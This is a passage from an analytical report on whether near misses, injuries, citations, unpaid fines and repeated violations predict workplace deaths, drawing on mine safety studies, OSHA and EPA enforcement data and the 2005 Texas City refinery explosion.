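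The second model also holds other incidents equal, so hours alone can't explain the drop from 6.63 to 1.37. The number of working days that a mine lost to injuries, including days on restricted duty, gives a cleaner comparison, because Yorio and Moore added only hours for this measure. Mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 17.34 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that had none. Holding hours equal cut this to 2.69. For mines with 1 to 16 days, it cut the odds ratio from 2.55 to 0.95, so size accounted for all of the apparent increase in risk.

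The average number of lost days per incident depends less on size than the total does, and its odds ratio shrank less, from 3.20 to 1.64 for averages above ten days. The researchers chose all these cutoffs after trying various groupings on the same data and did not test them on later years, so the odds ratios may be somewhat too high.

Hours were a strong predictor in the model with all four kinds of incident. A mine with ten times the hours of another had nearly six times the odds of a death. The odds rose less than the hours did, which suggests that small mines are more dangerous per hour. The same pattern appears outside mining. Mendeloff, Ko and colleagues, also in the NIOSH collection, report that smaller workplaces have higher death rates, and that the pattern is even stronger when the size of the parent firm is held equal. Small workplaces also compare worse with large ones as the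 injuries considered become more severe. The researchers take this as a sign that small workplaces underreport lesser injuries, so a small firm's clean injury log deserves some suspicion.

In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) presented the same results for a mining audience. They treat the estimates with and without hours as lower and upper bounds on the true effect. They reason that hours influence minor incidents as well as deaths, so holding hours equal could hide part of the link between the two. This concern is fair when two predictors are almost perfectly correlated, but here the correlations between hours and each kind of incident were only 0.14 to 0.36.

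It makes sense to let size count when predicting where the next death will occur, though a list of the largest mines would then give much of the same information. Only the estimates that hold hours worked equal are relevant to judging whether a particular mine is more dangerous than others like it.

Neither analysis held the type of mine equal. Moore and colleagues found that 73 percent of the near misses were roof falls, which happen in underground mines, and underground mines are also deadlier. Some of the link between near misses and deaths may therefore just reflect the difference between underground mines and gravel pits.

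### How many near misses equal one disabling injury

Both papers state that about 83 near misses have the same effect on the probability of a death as one disabling injury. This is an arithmetic mistake. The number seems to come from dividing 6.63 by 0.08, the extra risk from one near miss, but odds ratios multiply. Two near misses multiply the odds by 1.08 × 1.08, or about 1.17, and 83 would multiply them by almost 600.

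The right question is how many times 1.08 must be multiplied by itself to reach 6.63. On the model's log-odds scale, the answer is

ln 6.63 ÷ ln 1.08 = 1.892 ÷ 0.077 ≈ 25

So about 25 near misses match one disabling injury. With hours and other incidents held equal, the same calculation gives ln 1.37 ÷ ln 1.02, or about 16. Neither figure is precise. In the second model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the near-miss odds ratio is 1.01 to 1.03, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. That range alone allows anything from about 11 to 32 near misses per disabling injury. A mine manager should not use any of these numbers to convert near misses into disabling injuries.

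### Checks in other data

In *Enhancing severe injury surveillance* (2013), Poplin, Miller and colleagues had asked a similar question about US coal mines, using data from 1996 to 2006 that covered 16,008 "mine-years" (one mine in one year). A trained coder graded injuries on a medical scale from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable), and the researchers treated grade 3 and above as severe.

| | Death this year | No death | Total |
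|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injury last year | 13 | 140 | 153 |
| No severe injury last year | 182 | 15,673 | 15,855 |
| Total | 195 | 15,813 | 16,008 |

The odds ratio from this table is 8. After adjusting for the number of employees and for whether the mine was underground, Poplin and colleagues estimated that a mine with one severe injury had about twice the odds of a death as a mine with none (odds ratio 2.02, confidence interval 1.17 to 3.46). The two odds ratios come from slightly different calculations, but the drop from 8 to 2.02 is much like the one in Yorio and Moore's data. When Poplin and colleagues counted injuries of every grade, the adjusted odds ratio was only 1.08, a difference from 1 that could easily be due to chance.

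This is better evidence than the 1.37 because it accounts for the type of mine. But the severe injury grades included fatal injuries, so some of the "severe injuries" in the first year were probably deaths. Nearly a fifth of all injuries also lacked enough detail to grade.

A later study found weaker evidence that disabling injuries predict deaths. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, followed 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, with 413 fatal events. They tested each kind of incident separately and held only hours equal. The odds ratio for one more disabling injury was 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.54, so the data are compatible with a modest rise in risk, no change or a slight fall. The odds ratio was 1.03 for one more near miss and similarly small for the two other kinds of injury, but these three results were statistically significant.

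The estimate of 1.13 doesn't contradict the earlier 1.37, since their intervals overlap and they cover some of the same years. Disabling injuries are also rare, with only 1,010 in the 12 years. Few mines had one and then a death the following year, so a handful more or fewer such cases could change the estimate substantially.

The same researchers also tested whether fatal events predicted later near misses and injuries. In the year after a fatal event, mines reported 67 percent more near misses than expected for their hours, while injuries did not clearly change. Either these mines had become more hazardous or their staff had started reporting events they would previously have left unreported. If the second explanation is right, near-miss counts partly measure willingness to report, and a mine with no near misses on file may not have had fewer than other mines.

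### Dividing citations by inspection time

Citations need a similar adjustment, but they should be divided by inspection hours, which measure how much opportunity inspectors had to find violations, instead of hours worked, which measure the opportunity for accidents.

Dividing citations by inspection hours can reverse a comparison between mines. In fiscal year 2025, the average coal mine had about nine times as many citations as the average mine of other kinds, but coal mines had about 18 citations per 100 MSHA inspection hours, compared with 21 at the others.

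Inspection time can also make safer mines look worse. Morantz's research on underground coal mines found that unionized mines get longer, more frequent and more intense inspections, although the gap narrows at larger mines. Unionization was also associated with 27 to 83 percent fewer deaths. If the extra inspection leads to more citations, as one would expect, ranking mines by raw citation count will overstate the danger at many union mines.

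When Morantz and colleagues compared compliance with injury rates, they therefore used a measure that adjusts for inspection time. For each mine and quarter they calculated

score = log(1 + v) ÷ log(1 + h)

where v is the number of significant and substantial violations and h is the number of regular inspection hours on site. Higher scores mean worse compliance. If nobody inspected the mine, h is zero and the formula has no answer, because it would require dividing by zero. The researchers intended this, so that an uninspected mine could not pass for a compliant one.

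They chose logarithms to keep a few extreme mines from dominating, but the resulting score still depends partly on inspection time. A mine with 4 violations in 50 hours and one with 8 in 100 both have 8 violations per 100 hours, yet the first scores 0.41 and the second 0.48. The plain rate is easier to interpret for comparing two particular mines. Morantz and colleagues found in preliminary results that the link between compliance and injuries was strongest at small mines, but they did not report a corresponding result for deaths.

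Dividing citations by inspection hours makes the worst mines look somewhat better than they are, because MSHA's totals include the time inspectors spend on site writing citations. If an inspector looks around a mine for 10 hours, finds 20 violations and takes half an hour to write up each one, MSHA records 20 citations in 20 hours, or 100 per 100 hours, although the inspector was finding violations at twice that rate.

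Researchers need to take extra care with OSHA's records because visits are so irregular. Six citations from one visit suggest a worse workplace than six from six visits of the same length. Researchers must also count only citations that came before a death, because OSHA investigates after a death and often issues citations as a result. Otherwise, they would mistake citations that resulted from the death for warnings of it.

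For mines, a direct test could combine both adjustments:

log odds of a death next year = B₀ + B₁ × (citations per 100 inspection hours) + B₂ × log(hours worked) + B₃ × (1 if underground, 0 if not)

In this model, e to the power B₁ would be the odds ratio for one more citation per 100 inspection hours, comparing mines of the same type with the same hours. MSHA already collects all the data needed to estimate it. Until someone does so, the main evidence that citations predict deaths is the finding from construction that they "probably" do. The mining studies suggest that a raw association would shrink a great deal after adjustment.

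### What a higher risk means for one mine

At most about one mine in 450 had a death in fiscal year 2025, so most warnings from even a strong predictor would not be followed by a death. Such a predictor could still be useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

Suppose MSHA flagged the tenth of mines with the worst records, and those mines had three times the average risk. It could expect about eight of that year's 28 deaths to occur at the 1,257 flagged mines, compared with about three at the same number of mines chosen at random. But roughly 1,249 of the flagged mines, over 99 percent, would have no death, and about 20 deaths would occur at mines it had not flagged.

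Poplin and colleagues' table gives a real example with a much stronger signal. A death occurred in 8.5 percent of the mine-years that followed a severe injury and in 1.1 percent of the rest. Even so, 140 of the 153 mine-years that followed a severe injury had no death, and 182 of the 195 mine-years with a death did not follow a severe injury.

The numbers are even smaller for an ordinary employer. At the national rate of 3.3 deaths per 100,000 workers, a contractor with 50 employees would average one death about every 600 years. Many workplace deaths are traffic accidents or homicides, which OSHA mostly does not investigate. In the NIOSH collection, Schoenbaum and Goddard estimate that the agency investigates only about a third of all workplace deaths. The contractor would therefore average one death that OSHA investigates around every 1,800 years, or about every 600 years if its risk were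 tripled. A company that screens its contractors will almost never learn from its own experience whether the screening prevented a death.

For the same reason, a long period without a death is weak evidence of safety. A mine with average risk has about a 98 percent chance of going ten years without one, while a mine with three times that risk has about a 94 percent chance. The likelihood ratio for a death-free decade is 0.94 divided by 0.98, or about 0.96, so someone who suspected a mine was high-risk should be almost as suspicious after ten years without a death as before.

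## Deciding which violations to count

Deaths are hard to predict because they are so rare. Minor violations, however, are so common that most inspected sites have at least one, so having one does little to distinguish the dangerous sites from the rest. Someone reading a violation history therefore has to decide which entries deserve weight.

### When most sites have a violation

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026), for example, covers sites that generate large quantities of hazardous waste, usually at least 1,000 kilograms a month. From 2020 through 2024, federal and state inspectors visited 5,452 of these sites in 49 states and Washington, D.C. They found at least one violation at 68 percent of the sites and designated 395, or 7 percent of those visited, as significant noncompliers. This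 label applies to sites that expose people to hazardous waste or probably will, that violate the rules chronically, or that depart substantially from them.

Inspectors found violations in 4,661 inspections, or 54 percent of those with a known outcome. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, reported this as the number of sites with violations, which would be 85 percent of the sites inspected. But many sites were inspected more than once, so the number of inspections can't be used as the number of sites.

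The table below is approximate. It is based on the site figures and assumes that every significant noncomplier had at least one violation, since sites get that label for breaking the rules.

| | Significant noncomplier | Other | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 395 | 3,312 | 3,707 |
| No violation | 0 | 1,745 | 1,745 |
| All sites | 395 | 5,057 | 5,452 |

All of the significant noncompliers had a violation, but so did 65 percent of the other sites (3,312 of 5,057). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.65, or about 1.5. Learning that a site has a violation raises the probability that it is a significant noncomplier only from 7 percent to 11 percent.

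No outcome can do much better with a sign this common. The sites that have both the sign and the outcome cannot outnumber all the sites with the outcome, so

highest possible probability given the sign = base rate ÷ share of sites with the sign

A sign found at 68 percent of sites can raise the probability of a serious violation to at most 1 ÷ 0.68, or 1.47, times the base rate. If the true share had been 85 percent, the limit would have been 1.18 times. A sign found at 10 percent of sites could raise the probability to as much as ten times the base rate, though a rare sign will usually miss many of the sites that go on to have serious violations.

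The absence of a common violation can be more informative than its presence. Suppose that 7 percent of sites will have a serious violation, and that 90 percent of those sites have a minor violation now, compared with 68 percent of all sites. Finding a minor violation would raise the probability of a serious one from 7 percent to about 9 percent, while a clean inspection would lower it to about 2 percent. This applies only to sites that inspectors have examined.

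Water pollution records are similar. The *Democratizing Data Summary Report* (2020) from EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data, counts 111 Clean Water Act violations per 100 operating facilities in 2019. At that rate, one violation in a year is not unusual, although the average doesn't show how many facilities had none, because a few plants can have dozens each.

### Why a larger count is only a partial remedy

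Counting violations, rather than only recording whether there are any, should help somewhat. The hazardous-waste sites with violations had a median of four but an average of about six, so some had far more than the rest. But the count depends on who inspects. Violators had a median of three violations where states led the inspection, four where the EPA did, and eight where they inspected jointly. Federal inspectors may choose worse sites, look harder, or both.

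States also differ in how readily they call a violator serious. In Wisconsin, 91 percent of inspected sites had a violation but only 1 percent were significant noncompliers. In Louisiana the figures were 59 percent and 22 percent. Texas inspected 307 sites, found violations at 66 percent and designated one site a significant noncomplier. Differences in how sites manage hazardous waste are unlikely to explain the roughly twentyfold gap between Louisiana and Wisconsin. A count is most useful for comparing sites under the same regulator, preferably after similar numbers of inspections.

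Counting only serious violations doesn't narrow OSHA's records much. Serious violations made up 70 percent of all those the agency found in fiscal year 2002, according to ISHN's *No retreat OSHA boasts of enforcement increases*. Around the same time, OSHA was inspecting workplaces with the highest injury rates, and its head, John Henshaw, said in ISHN's *No retreat on enforcement* that nearly 75 percent of those inspected had serious, repeat or willful violations. Henshaw took this as proof that inspectors were going to the right places. He may have been right, but if 75 percent of these workplaces had such violations, their average risk of any outcome could be at most a third higher than that of the whole group. MSHA's "significant and substantial" label is more selective, since it covers 18 percent of mine citations.

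### Violations that recur over several years

A single violation may be bad luck, but a site with violations at every inspection probably has a lasting problem. Suppose inspectors find violations on 45 percent of visits to well-run plants and 80 percent of visits to badly run ones. One visit with a violation has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.8, in favor of the plant being badly run. If the visits are independent, three such visits in a row have a combined ratio of 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8, or nearly 6. A clean fourth visit, with a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.55, would lower the combined ratio to about 2.

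Inspections of the same site are not fully independent, because the same inspector may return or one slow repair may lead to several violations. Where violations are common, a run of them can also occur by chance. If every hazardous-waste site had the same 54 percent chance of a violation at each inspection, 16 percent would have violations at three consecutive inspections. On the same assumption, in Wisconsin, where 90 percent of inspections find a violation, 59 percent of sites would have violations at five in a row.

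The most direct evidence on repetition comes from a July 2026 study in the *International Journal of Operations and Production Management*. The researchers followed 9,004 US manufacturing establishments from 2016 to 2020, with 32,943 yearly observations. They combined employers' injury reports to OSHA with the agency's enforcement records and data on regulation. They related inspections and violations to later accident rates using a linear mixed effects model, a form of regression that allows for lasting differences between establishments.

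| Enforcement record | Later accident rate |
|---|---|
| An inspection, with or without violations | About 2 percent lower the following year |
| An isolated violation | No significant association |
| Violations repeated over multiple years | Higher |

The reduction followed planned inspections and those prompted by referrals, but not those prompted by complaints. The researchers suggest that an inspection draws managers' attention to safety, while repeated violations mean that unsafe practices have become part of how a plant operates. They describe isolated violations as weak signals.

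The abstract gives a size only for the effect of inspections, so readers can't use it to calculate how much repeated violations should raise an estimate for a particular plant. Isolated violations had no significant association, but they could still raise risk by an amount too small for the data to detect, especially if some are trivial mistakes and others are early signs of trouble.

The researchers also call their results associations. Many OSHA visits follow injuries or complaints, so repeated violations could partly reflect earlier accidents. The accident rates come only from employers that filed reports. The outcome is also the accident rate, not deaths. Liu, Mendeloff and colleagues found in their contractor study that lost-workday injury rates did not predict deaths.

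Repetition in this sense differs from a "repeat" citation. In an interpretation letter, OSHA (1999) cited a 1979 decision that a violation can count as a repeat no matter how long after the first it occurs, even at a different worksite. A company with 300 warehouses therefore has many more chances of a repeat citation than a company with one. The July 2026 study measured persistence over years, which is closer to what someone judging a single plant needs to know.

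The period over which violations are counted also matters. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine Operations* (2019) reports on 15,954 mine operators that had severe violations between 2000 and 2017. Severe violations were those classed as significant and substantial, and those involving high negligence or reckless disregard. About 74 percent of these operators had repeated severe violations during the period. By the formula above, their risk of any outcome could be at most 35 percent above the average for the whole group. About 38 percent had repeated severe violations in at least five years, and their risk could in principle be up to 2.6 times the average.

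Even the stricter test favors new operators. The better measure is the share of inspections, or of inspected years, in which a site had a violation. A site with violations in four of five inspections is probably worse than one with violations in four of twenty.

Repeated citations for one hazard may be more predictive than the same number spread across many rules. NPR's *Coal mines keep operating despite injuries, violations and millions in fines* describes the Aracoma Alma mine in West Virginia, which inspectors cited more than 120 times in two years for violations related to falling rock. In December 2010, a 300-pound slab fell from the mine's roof and crushed a miner, Jack Blankenship, who survived with a fractured spine. A single case can't show how often mines with similar citations avoid such an accident.

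### Violations under another regulator

A plant may have a long OSHA record because OSHA inspects it often or because its local inspectors are strict. These factors are less likely to explain its environmental violations, which a separate agency records. If managers neglect rules in general, its pollution record could help predict workplace hazards before OSHA inspects the plant.

*Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (Finkel 2013) described an attempt to use this idea. Finkel, a former OSHA official then at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues merged OSHA's 2008 and 2009 inspection results with EPA data on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste. They sorted workplaces into four groups: never inspected by the EPA, in full compliance, occasionally in violation over the previous three years, and in violation most or all of the time.

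At every percentile, OSHA's penalties rose with each step, so a few very large fines cannot explain the pattern. On average, conditions were more than five times as severe at the EPA's problem sites as at sites it had not inspected.

"Severe" here means that OSHA imposed larger penalties, which depend partly on the size of the business. For example, a small firm whose fine is halved because of its size would pay half as much as a large firm for an identical hazard. Large plants also tend to have more violations to fine.

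Industry is an even more obvious problem, because the sites that the EPA watches closely include chemical works, refineries and other heavy industry, while those it has never inspected include many workplaces with little pollution to regulate. Some of the fivefold gap must reflect this difference, and Finkel does not mention any adjustment for industry or size. Comparing the EPA's problem sites with its fully compliant ones would be fairer, since the agency had taken an interest in both. Penalties were higher at the problem sites in that comparison too, but Finkel does not give the ratio.

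Finkel's team planned a much better test. They intended to check whether the deaths OSHA investigated from 2010 to 2012 happened at firms whose earlier records should have prompted an inspection. No results appear to have been published.

A study of a single industry answers part of the objection. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) examined why some US paper mills comply with air pollution rules more often than others. Mills with water pollution or OSHA violations complied less often, as did large mills, old mills and mills that make pulp. Characteristics of the parent firm generally made no significant difference. In preliminary work on 1990s data that included oil and steel plants, they again found that plants with water violations were less likely to comply with air rules.

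Because the plants were all paper mills, differences between industries, such as paper mills and offices, cannot explain the pattern. This makes it better evidence than Finkel's that plants that violate one regulator's rules tend to violate another's. But the outcome was ordinary compliance with air rules, which is very different from a serious violation or a death.

*What combined federal enforcement data reveals* (2026), by the data vendor FastDOL, does include deaths. It compares about half a million employers, grouped by how many federal agencies had enforcement records on them.

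| Agencies with records | Employers | Share with a worker death on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,238 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 256,934 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 41,652 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 7,168 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,717 | 8.4% |

Across all five groups, about 3 percent of employers had a death on record. Having records with five agencies has a likelihood ratio of about 3, which would be impressive if confirmed. But only one in 300 employers had records with that many agencies, and they made up about 1 percent of the employers with deaths.

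The ratio is probably unreliable, because FastDOL shows no adjustment for employer size. At the national death rate, an employer with 5,000 workers would average a death about every six years. Such an employer is also more likely than a small one to run an EPA-regulated plant or have a wage dispute. The order of events is also unclear, since a death can bring an OSHA investigation and add an agency to the list. The associations between injuries and deaths at mines shrank greatly once researchers controlled for size, and the same could happen here.

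### Unpaid fines

How an employer responds to a citation may be more informative than the violation itself, because almost any mine can have a violation but only a minority ignore the fine.

NPR and the trade publication *Mine Safety and Health News* analyzed 20 years of mine records through early 2014 and found that about 2,700 owners, some 7 percent of US mining companies, had failed to pay nearly $70 million in fines. Mines with overdue fines had injury rates 50 percent higher than mines that paid. While their fines were overdue, these mines reported close to 4,000 injuries, including 25 deaths and 58 permanent disabilities.

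The journalists excluded debts less than 90 days overdue so that slow processing would not make an operator look delinquent. Fines still under appeal don't count either, because MSHA treats a fine as delinquent only if the operator has not challenged it or has lost the challenge. Anyone using delinquency as a predictor should also exclude fines under appeal, since operators have a legal right to contest them.

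The injury rate accounts for hours worked, so workforce size alone can't produce the gap, but other differences between mines could. Small, independent companies are among the most persistent debtors, and small mines tend to be more dangerous per hour worked. Companies short of money may skip both fines and maintenance. Underground coal mines are more dangerous than quarries and may be more common among the debtors. WFPL's *NPR investigation finds links between mine safety, delinquent fines* reports that the injury rate "increases dramatically" for underground coal mines. If this means the gap is even wider among underground coal mines alone, the type of mine can't fully explain it.

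The violations at mines with overdue fines were not unusually severe, so it would have been hard to identify those mines by severity alone. About 40,000 of their 130,000 recorded violations, or 31 percent, were significant and substantial. According to the Labor Department's auditors, the share among all operators was 32 percent in 2000–2005 and 23 percent in 2012–2017.

The NPR investigation prompted the Labor Department audit, which reached the opposite conclusion. The auditors found no correlation between the percentage of fines that operators paid and their average number of accidents causing death or permanent injury. Operators that had paid less than half of their fines did not differ significantly from those that had paid everything. Operators that had paid more than 99 percent, but not all, had the highest average. The 20 operators with the most severe accidents had paid 98 percent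 of their fines on average.

These results weaken NPR's finding less than they seem to, because the auditors counted accidents without dividing by hours worked. A large operator with thousands of fines is likely to have one or two outstanding at any time, which puts it in the "more than 99 percent" group. It will also have more accidents because it employs more people.

MPR News' *Mines no safer despite $1 billion in fines, federal audit says* (2019) also notes that the auditors grouped mines by operator, which can hide one dangerous mine among several good ones, and did not say whether they measured safety only while fines were overdue. Wes Addington, a lawyer who had done his own analysis of unpaid fines, criticized the auditors for mixing coal mines with other kinds.

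Unpaid fines were nearly useless, though, for predicting one outcome in the audit, the recurrence of severe violations. These recurred at 77 percent of the operators that did not pay and 73 percent of those that did, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Recurrence over 18 years was so common in both groups that there was little room for a difference, and operators that don't pay may also go out of business sooner, leaving them less time to repeat a violation.

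NPR's 50 percent figure is the better guide to danger per hour, but it covers only injuries. If deaths followed the same ratio, which NPR did not establish, an annual risk of death of one in 450 would become one in 300. Fines that result from a disaster also cannot be used to predict it. An explosion at the Kentucky Darby mine killed five men in 2006, and the mine's operators still owed $500,000 in fines for it eight years later. Those fines could only have served as a warning about the eight other mines that one of the owners controlled.

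### False and missing reports

Missing reports are too common to be a strong sign of serious violations. Since 59 percent of establishments failed to file their injury reports with OSHA, a missing report can raise a plant's estimated risk to at most 1.7 times the average. Many missing reports have innocent explanations, so before counting one, an analyst should check that the plant had to file it, that no agency lost it or failed to pass it on, and that the plant had received a reminder.

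A missing report matters more if the plant was over its limits during the period the report should have covered. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the first readings from water plants that resumed reporting after a gap of several months with readings from similar plants that never stopped. If the plants with gaps were more often far over their limits, missing reports would be a useful sign of serious violations. The studies of water permits described earlier did not make this comparison.

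Deliberately false reports are a different matter, because someone has chosen to deceive the regulator. They also change the value of the other evidence. If 10 percent of plants have a serious violation, and a year of clean self-reported readings has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, those readings lower the probability to about 3 percent. If the plant turns out to have invented them, the ratio returns to 1 and the probability to 10 percent, before considering what one might infer about the managers from the deception.

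Inspectors rarely catch false records, though. Among workplaces that OSHA inspected again within a year of a round of targeted inspections, only about 0.3 percent received a citation for record-keeping. If even 5 percent of employers kept inaccurate injury logs, inspectors cited only about one in 15 of them. The absence of a record-keeping citation is therefore almost no reassurance, but a citation could be a strong warning sign if it involved concealment rather than a clerical error. No study discussed here has measured how often serious accidents follow a false report.

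### Ranking the signs

These signs overlap, so their likelihood ratios should not simply be multiplied. A struggling company might have repeated violations, unpaid fines and late reports, all because it has run out of money. If each had a ratio of 2, multiplying them would give 8, but the true combined ratio could be much closer to 2.

The table below ranks signs by the strength of the evidence that they help predict serious harm or later violations. False reports would rank higher if the ranking were based on reasoning alone. Only the row on serious OSHA violations is based on a study that tested whether the sign predicts later deaths, controlling for employer size.

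| Sign | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Violations repeated over several years | Higher accident rates among 9,004 manufacturing establishments | Moderate for accidents, untested for deaths |
| Violations under another regulator | Lower air compliance at paper mills (Gray and Shadbegian); larger OSHA penalties at EPA problem sites (Finkel) | Moderate for other violations, weak for serious harm |
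| Serious OSHA violations | "Probably" more later deaths in construction, no clear relation in manufacturing | Weak to moderate, depending on industry |
| Unpaid fines | Injury rates 50 percent higher (NPR); no correlation with accident counts (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General) | Weak to moderate for injuries |
| False reports | No direct test, but they undermine the rest of a plant's record | Untested |
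| Missing reports | No direct test, and many have clerical causes | Untested, probably weak |
| One isolated minor violation | No significant association with later accident rates, and most inspected sites have at least one | Little or no value |

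## Checking whether minor and major harm have the same causes

Ranking violations by repetition or unpaid fines ignores what each violation was about. A refinery could fix every blocked walkway and unlabeled bottle it was cited for and still explode because of a corroded pipe that no inspector had examined. The strongest objection to treating minor breaches as warnings is that disasters may come from hazards that everyday citations and injuries do not measure. If so, even an accurate count of minor breaches would do little to predict a disaster.

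### The dispute over common causes

Manuele objected that severe injuries often come without warning. Yorio and Moore describe him as trying to "debunk" the idea that reducing minor injuries will reduce severe ones in proportion. Heinrich's triangle is little evidence for or against this idea, because any data in which minor harm is more common than major harm will form a triangle, whatever the causes.

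Manuele's argument is theoretical, and studies that compared causes directly have had conflicting results. Yorio and Moore report that a study of Finnish construction by Saloniemi and Oksanen found distinct causes for accidents of different severity. Wright and van der Schaaf studied railways and found that minor and severe events had consistent causes.

Each finding could be right for its own industry. A train that passes a red signal usually meets nothing on the track ahead. If it does hit another train, people may die, but the driver made the same mistake and chance decided the outcome. On a building site, most minor injuries have different causes from deaths. A bricklayer who strains their back while lifting was never close to dying from it, but one who slips on a scaffold and grabs the rail could easily have been killed.

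The answer also depends on how finely researchers sort the causes. Working without gloves and skipping a pressure test have the same cause under a broad category such as "failure to follow procedure", but different causes if researchers record the equipment involved. Broad categories make shared causes easier to find, so a study's conclusion is hard to interpret without its list of categories.

### What injures miners and what kills them

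Mine records use the same list of causes for every level of harm. Moore and colleagues tabulated the ten most common causes at each level from 2000 to 2012. The table below shows the main ones, and a dash means the cause was not in the top ten for that level.

| Cause | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Other reportable injuries | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
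| Powered haulage (trucks, conveyors and similar) | 29% | 15% | 10% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 24% | 11% | 15% | – |
| Slips and falls | 10% | 3% | 25% | 12% | – |
| Dust explosions | 9% | – | – | – | 4% |
| Roof falls | 9% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 73% |
| Electrical | 6% | – | – | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Handling materials | – | 46% | 34% | 35% | – |
| Hand tools | – | 7% | 9% | 21% | – |
| Hoisting | – | 0.3% | – | – | 14% |

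Handling materials caused about a third of the lesser injuries and nearly half of the disabling ones, but it was not among the ten leading causes of death, the tenth of which accounted for only 1.3 percent of deaths. If the industry had eliminated every injury from handling materials and hand tools, its count of "other reportable" injuries would have fallen by 56 percent, but its deaths would have fallen by less than 3 percent.

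Minor injuries from some other causes deserve more attention. Powered haulage's share of deaths was about five times its share of other reportable injuries, and for electrical accidents the ratio was about eleven. One electric shock in a mine's injury log is therefore more concerning than several strained backs.

These ratios come from industry totals, so they do not show that a mine with a minor haulage injury is more likely than other mines to have a haulage death. Moore and colleagues did not fit separate models for each cause because there were too few deaths. The categories are also broad. A driver jolted on a rough road and a miner crushed by a reversing truck could both count as haulage accidents, although a smoother road would not have prevented the second accident.

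The near-miss column reflects the reporting rules as well as the hazards. The reportable events that Yorio and Moore list do not include a truck narrowly missing someone, so a mine could have such close calls every week and still report no near misses. Its managers would have to record these close calls themselves to get warnings of the most common kind of fatal accident.

The table also casts doubt on one explanation for the results of the mining regressions. With hours worked held equal, disabling injuries and near misses still predicted deaths, but lesser injuries did not. Moore and colleagues suggest that the causes of lesser injuries may be less similar to the causes of deaths. One way to check is to take, for each cause, the smaller of its share of deaths and its share of another kind of incident, then add up these smaller shares. The total would be 100 percent if both kinds of incident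 had the same distribution of causes.

By this measure, the causes of deaths overlap by about 40 percent with those of disabling injuries, 38 percent with those of each of the two lesser kinds of injury, and only 15 percent with those of near misses. Causes outside the top ten could raise these figures by a few percentage points. Near misses predicted deaths even though their causes were the least similar to those of deaths. The most likely reason is that roof falls happen at underground mines, which are deadlier in general.

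Dust explosions are most like the disasters that the objection is about. They caused 9 percent of deaths, many of them in the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people. But they were not among the top ten causes of any kind of nonfatal injury, so an injury log would rarely help predict one. The near misses do include ignitions and explosions that hurt nobody.

### The Texas City explosion

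The same gap between injuries and disasters existed at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. An explosion there on March 23, 2005, killed 15 workers and injured 180. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report on the explosion by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

Operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separates liquid hydrocarbons. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into it while the outlet valve was closed. Shortly before the explosion the liquid was 158 feet deep, but a faulty gauge showed about 8 feet. The tower overflowed, and the pressure opened relief valves that sent the liquid to a "blowdown drum", a vessel for emergency discharges with a stack open to the air. The drum overflowed too, and liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated and formed a cloud, which an idling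 pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were in or near contractors' trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum.

The refinery had been doing well by the usual measure of workplace safety, its rate of recordable injuries. In 2004 that rate was the lowest in the refinery's history and about a third of the industry average, although three workers died there that year. BP's version of the rate gave a death the same weight as an injury. The rate was also the only safety measure in the site's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004. A BP vice president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved.

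The true injury rate may have been higher, since the site's 2005 business plan warned that staff were not reporting all incidents for fear of the consequences. But even a complete count would have consisted mostly of everyday accidents, and the records of leaks, repairs and startups were much more alarming.

| Measure | Before the explosion |
|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment across the refinery | 399 in 2002, rising to 607 in 2004 |
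| Process-safety action items closed, against a target of 90 percent | 95 percent in 2002, falling to 79 percent in 2004 |
| Earlier startups of the same tower, over five years | Liquid rose above the gauge's range in 15 of 19 |
| Serious releases from the unit's blowdown system, 1994 to 2004 | Eight, including two fires and six clouds of flammable vapor |

Some of these events closely resembled the disaster. In February 1994 another tower in the same unit overfilled after a faulty gauge misled its operators, and vapor escaped through the blowdown stack. Amoco, which then owned the refinery, investigated and called for a review of whether the blowdown system was adequate, but nobody signed off the review as complete. In 2004 liquid filled the drum of a neighboring unit, the drum's high-level alarm failed, and 840 gallons of hydrocarbons spilled but did not ignite. BP's investigators focused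 on operator error and the broken alarm, and did not question the size of the drum or the open stack.

Some of the lapses would have looked like paperwork problems. Federal rules required BP to study whether the tower's relief system could cope with an emergency. By 2005 that study was 13 years overdue (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007), and the drum proved too small. Supervisors also knew before the startup that the level gauge was faulty, but signed off on equipment checks that no one had done. An overdue study or a false signature matters far more than an ordinary late report if the missing work would have revealed a fatal weakness.

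### What the investigators concluded

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed failings at every level of BP, including years of cost-cutting and poor maintenance. It concluded that BP had mistaken the low injury rate for evidence of process safety. BP had measured and rewarded the prevention of everyday injuries while its defenses against explosions deteriorated.

At the Board's urging, BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) examined safety management at all five of BP's US refineries, but it was not asked to find the cause of the explosion. Everyday hazards mostly hurt one worker at a time, while process hazards can harm many people at once. The panel found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

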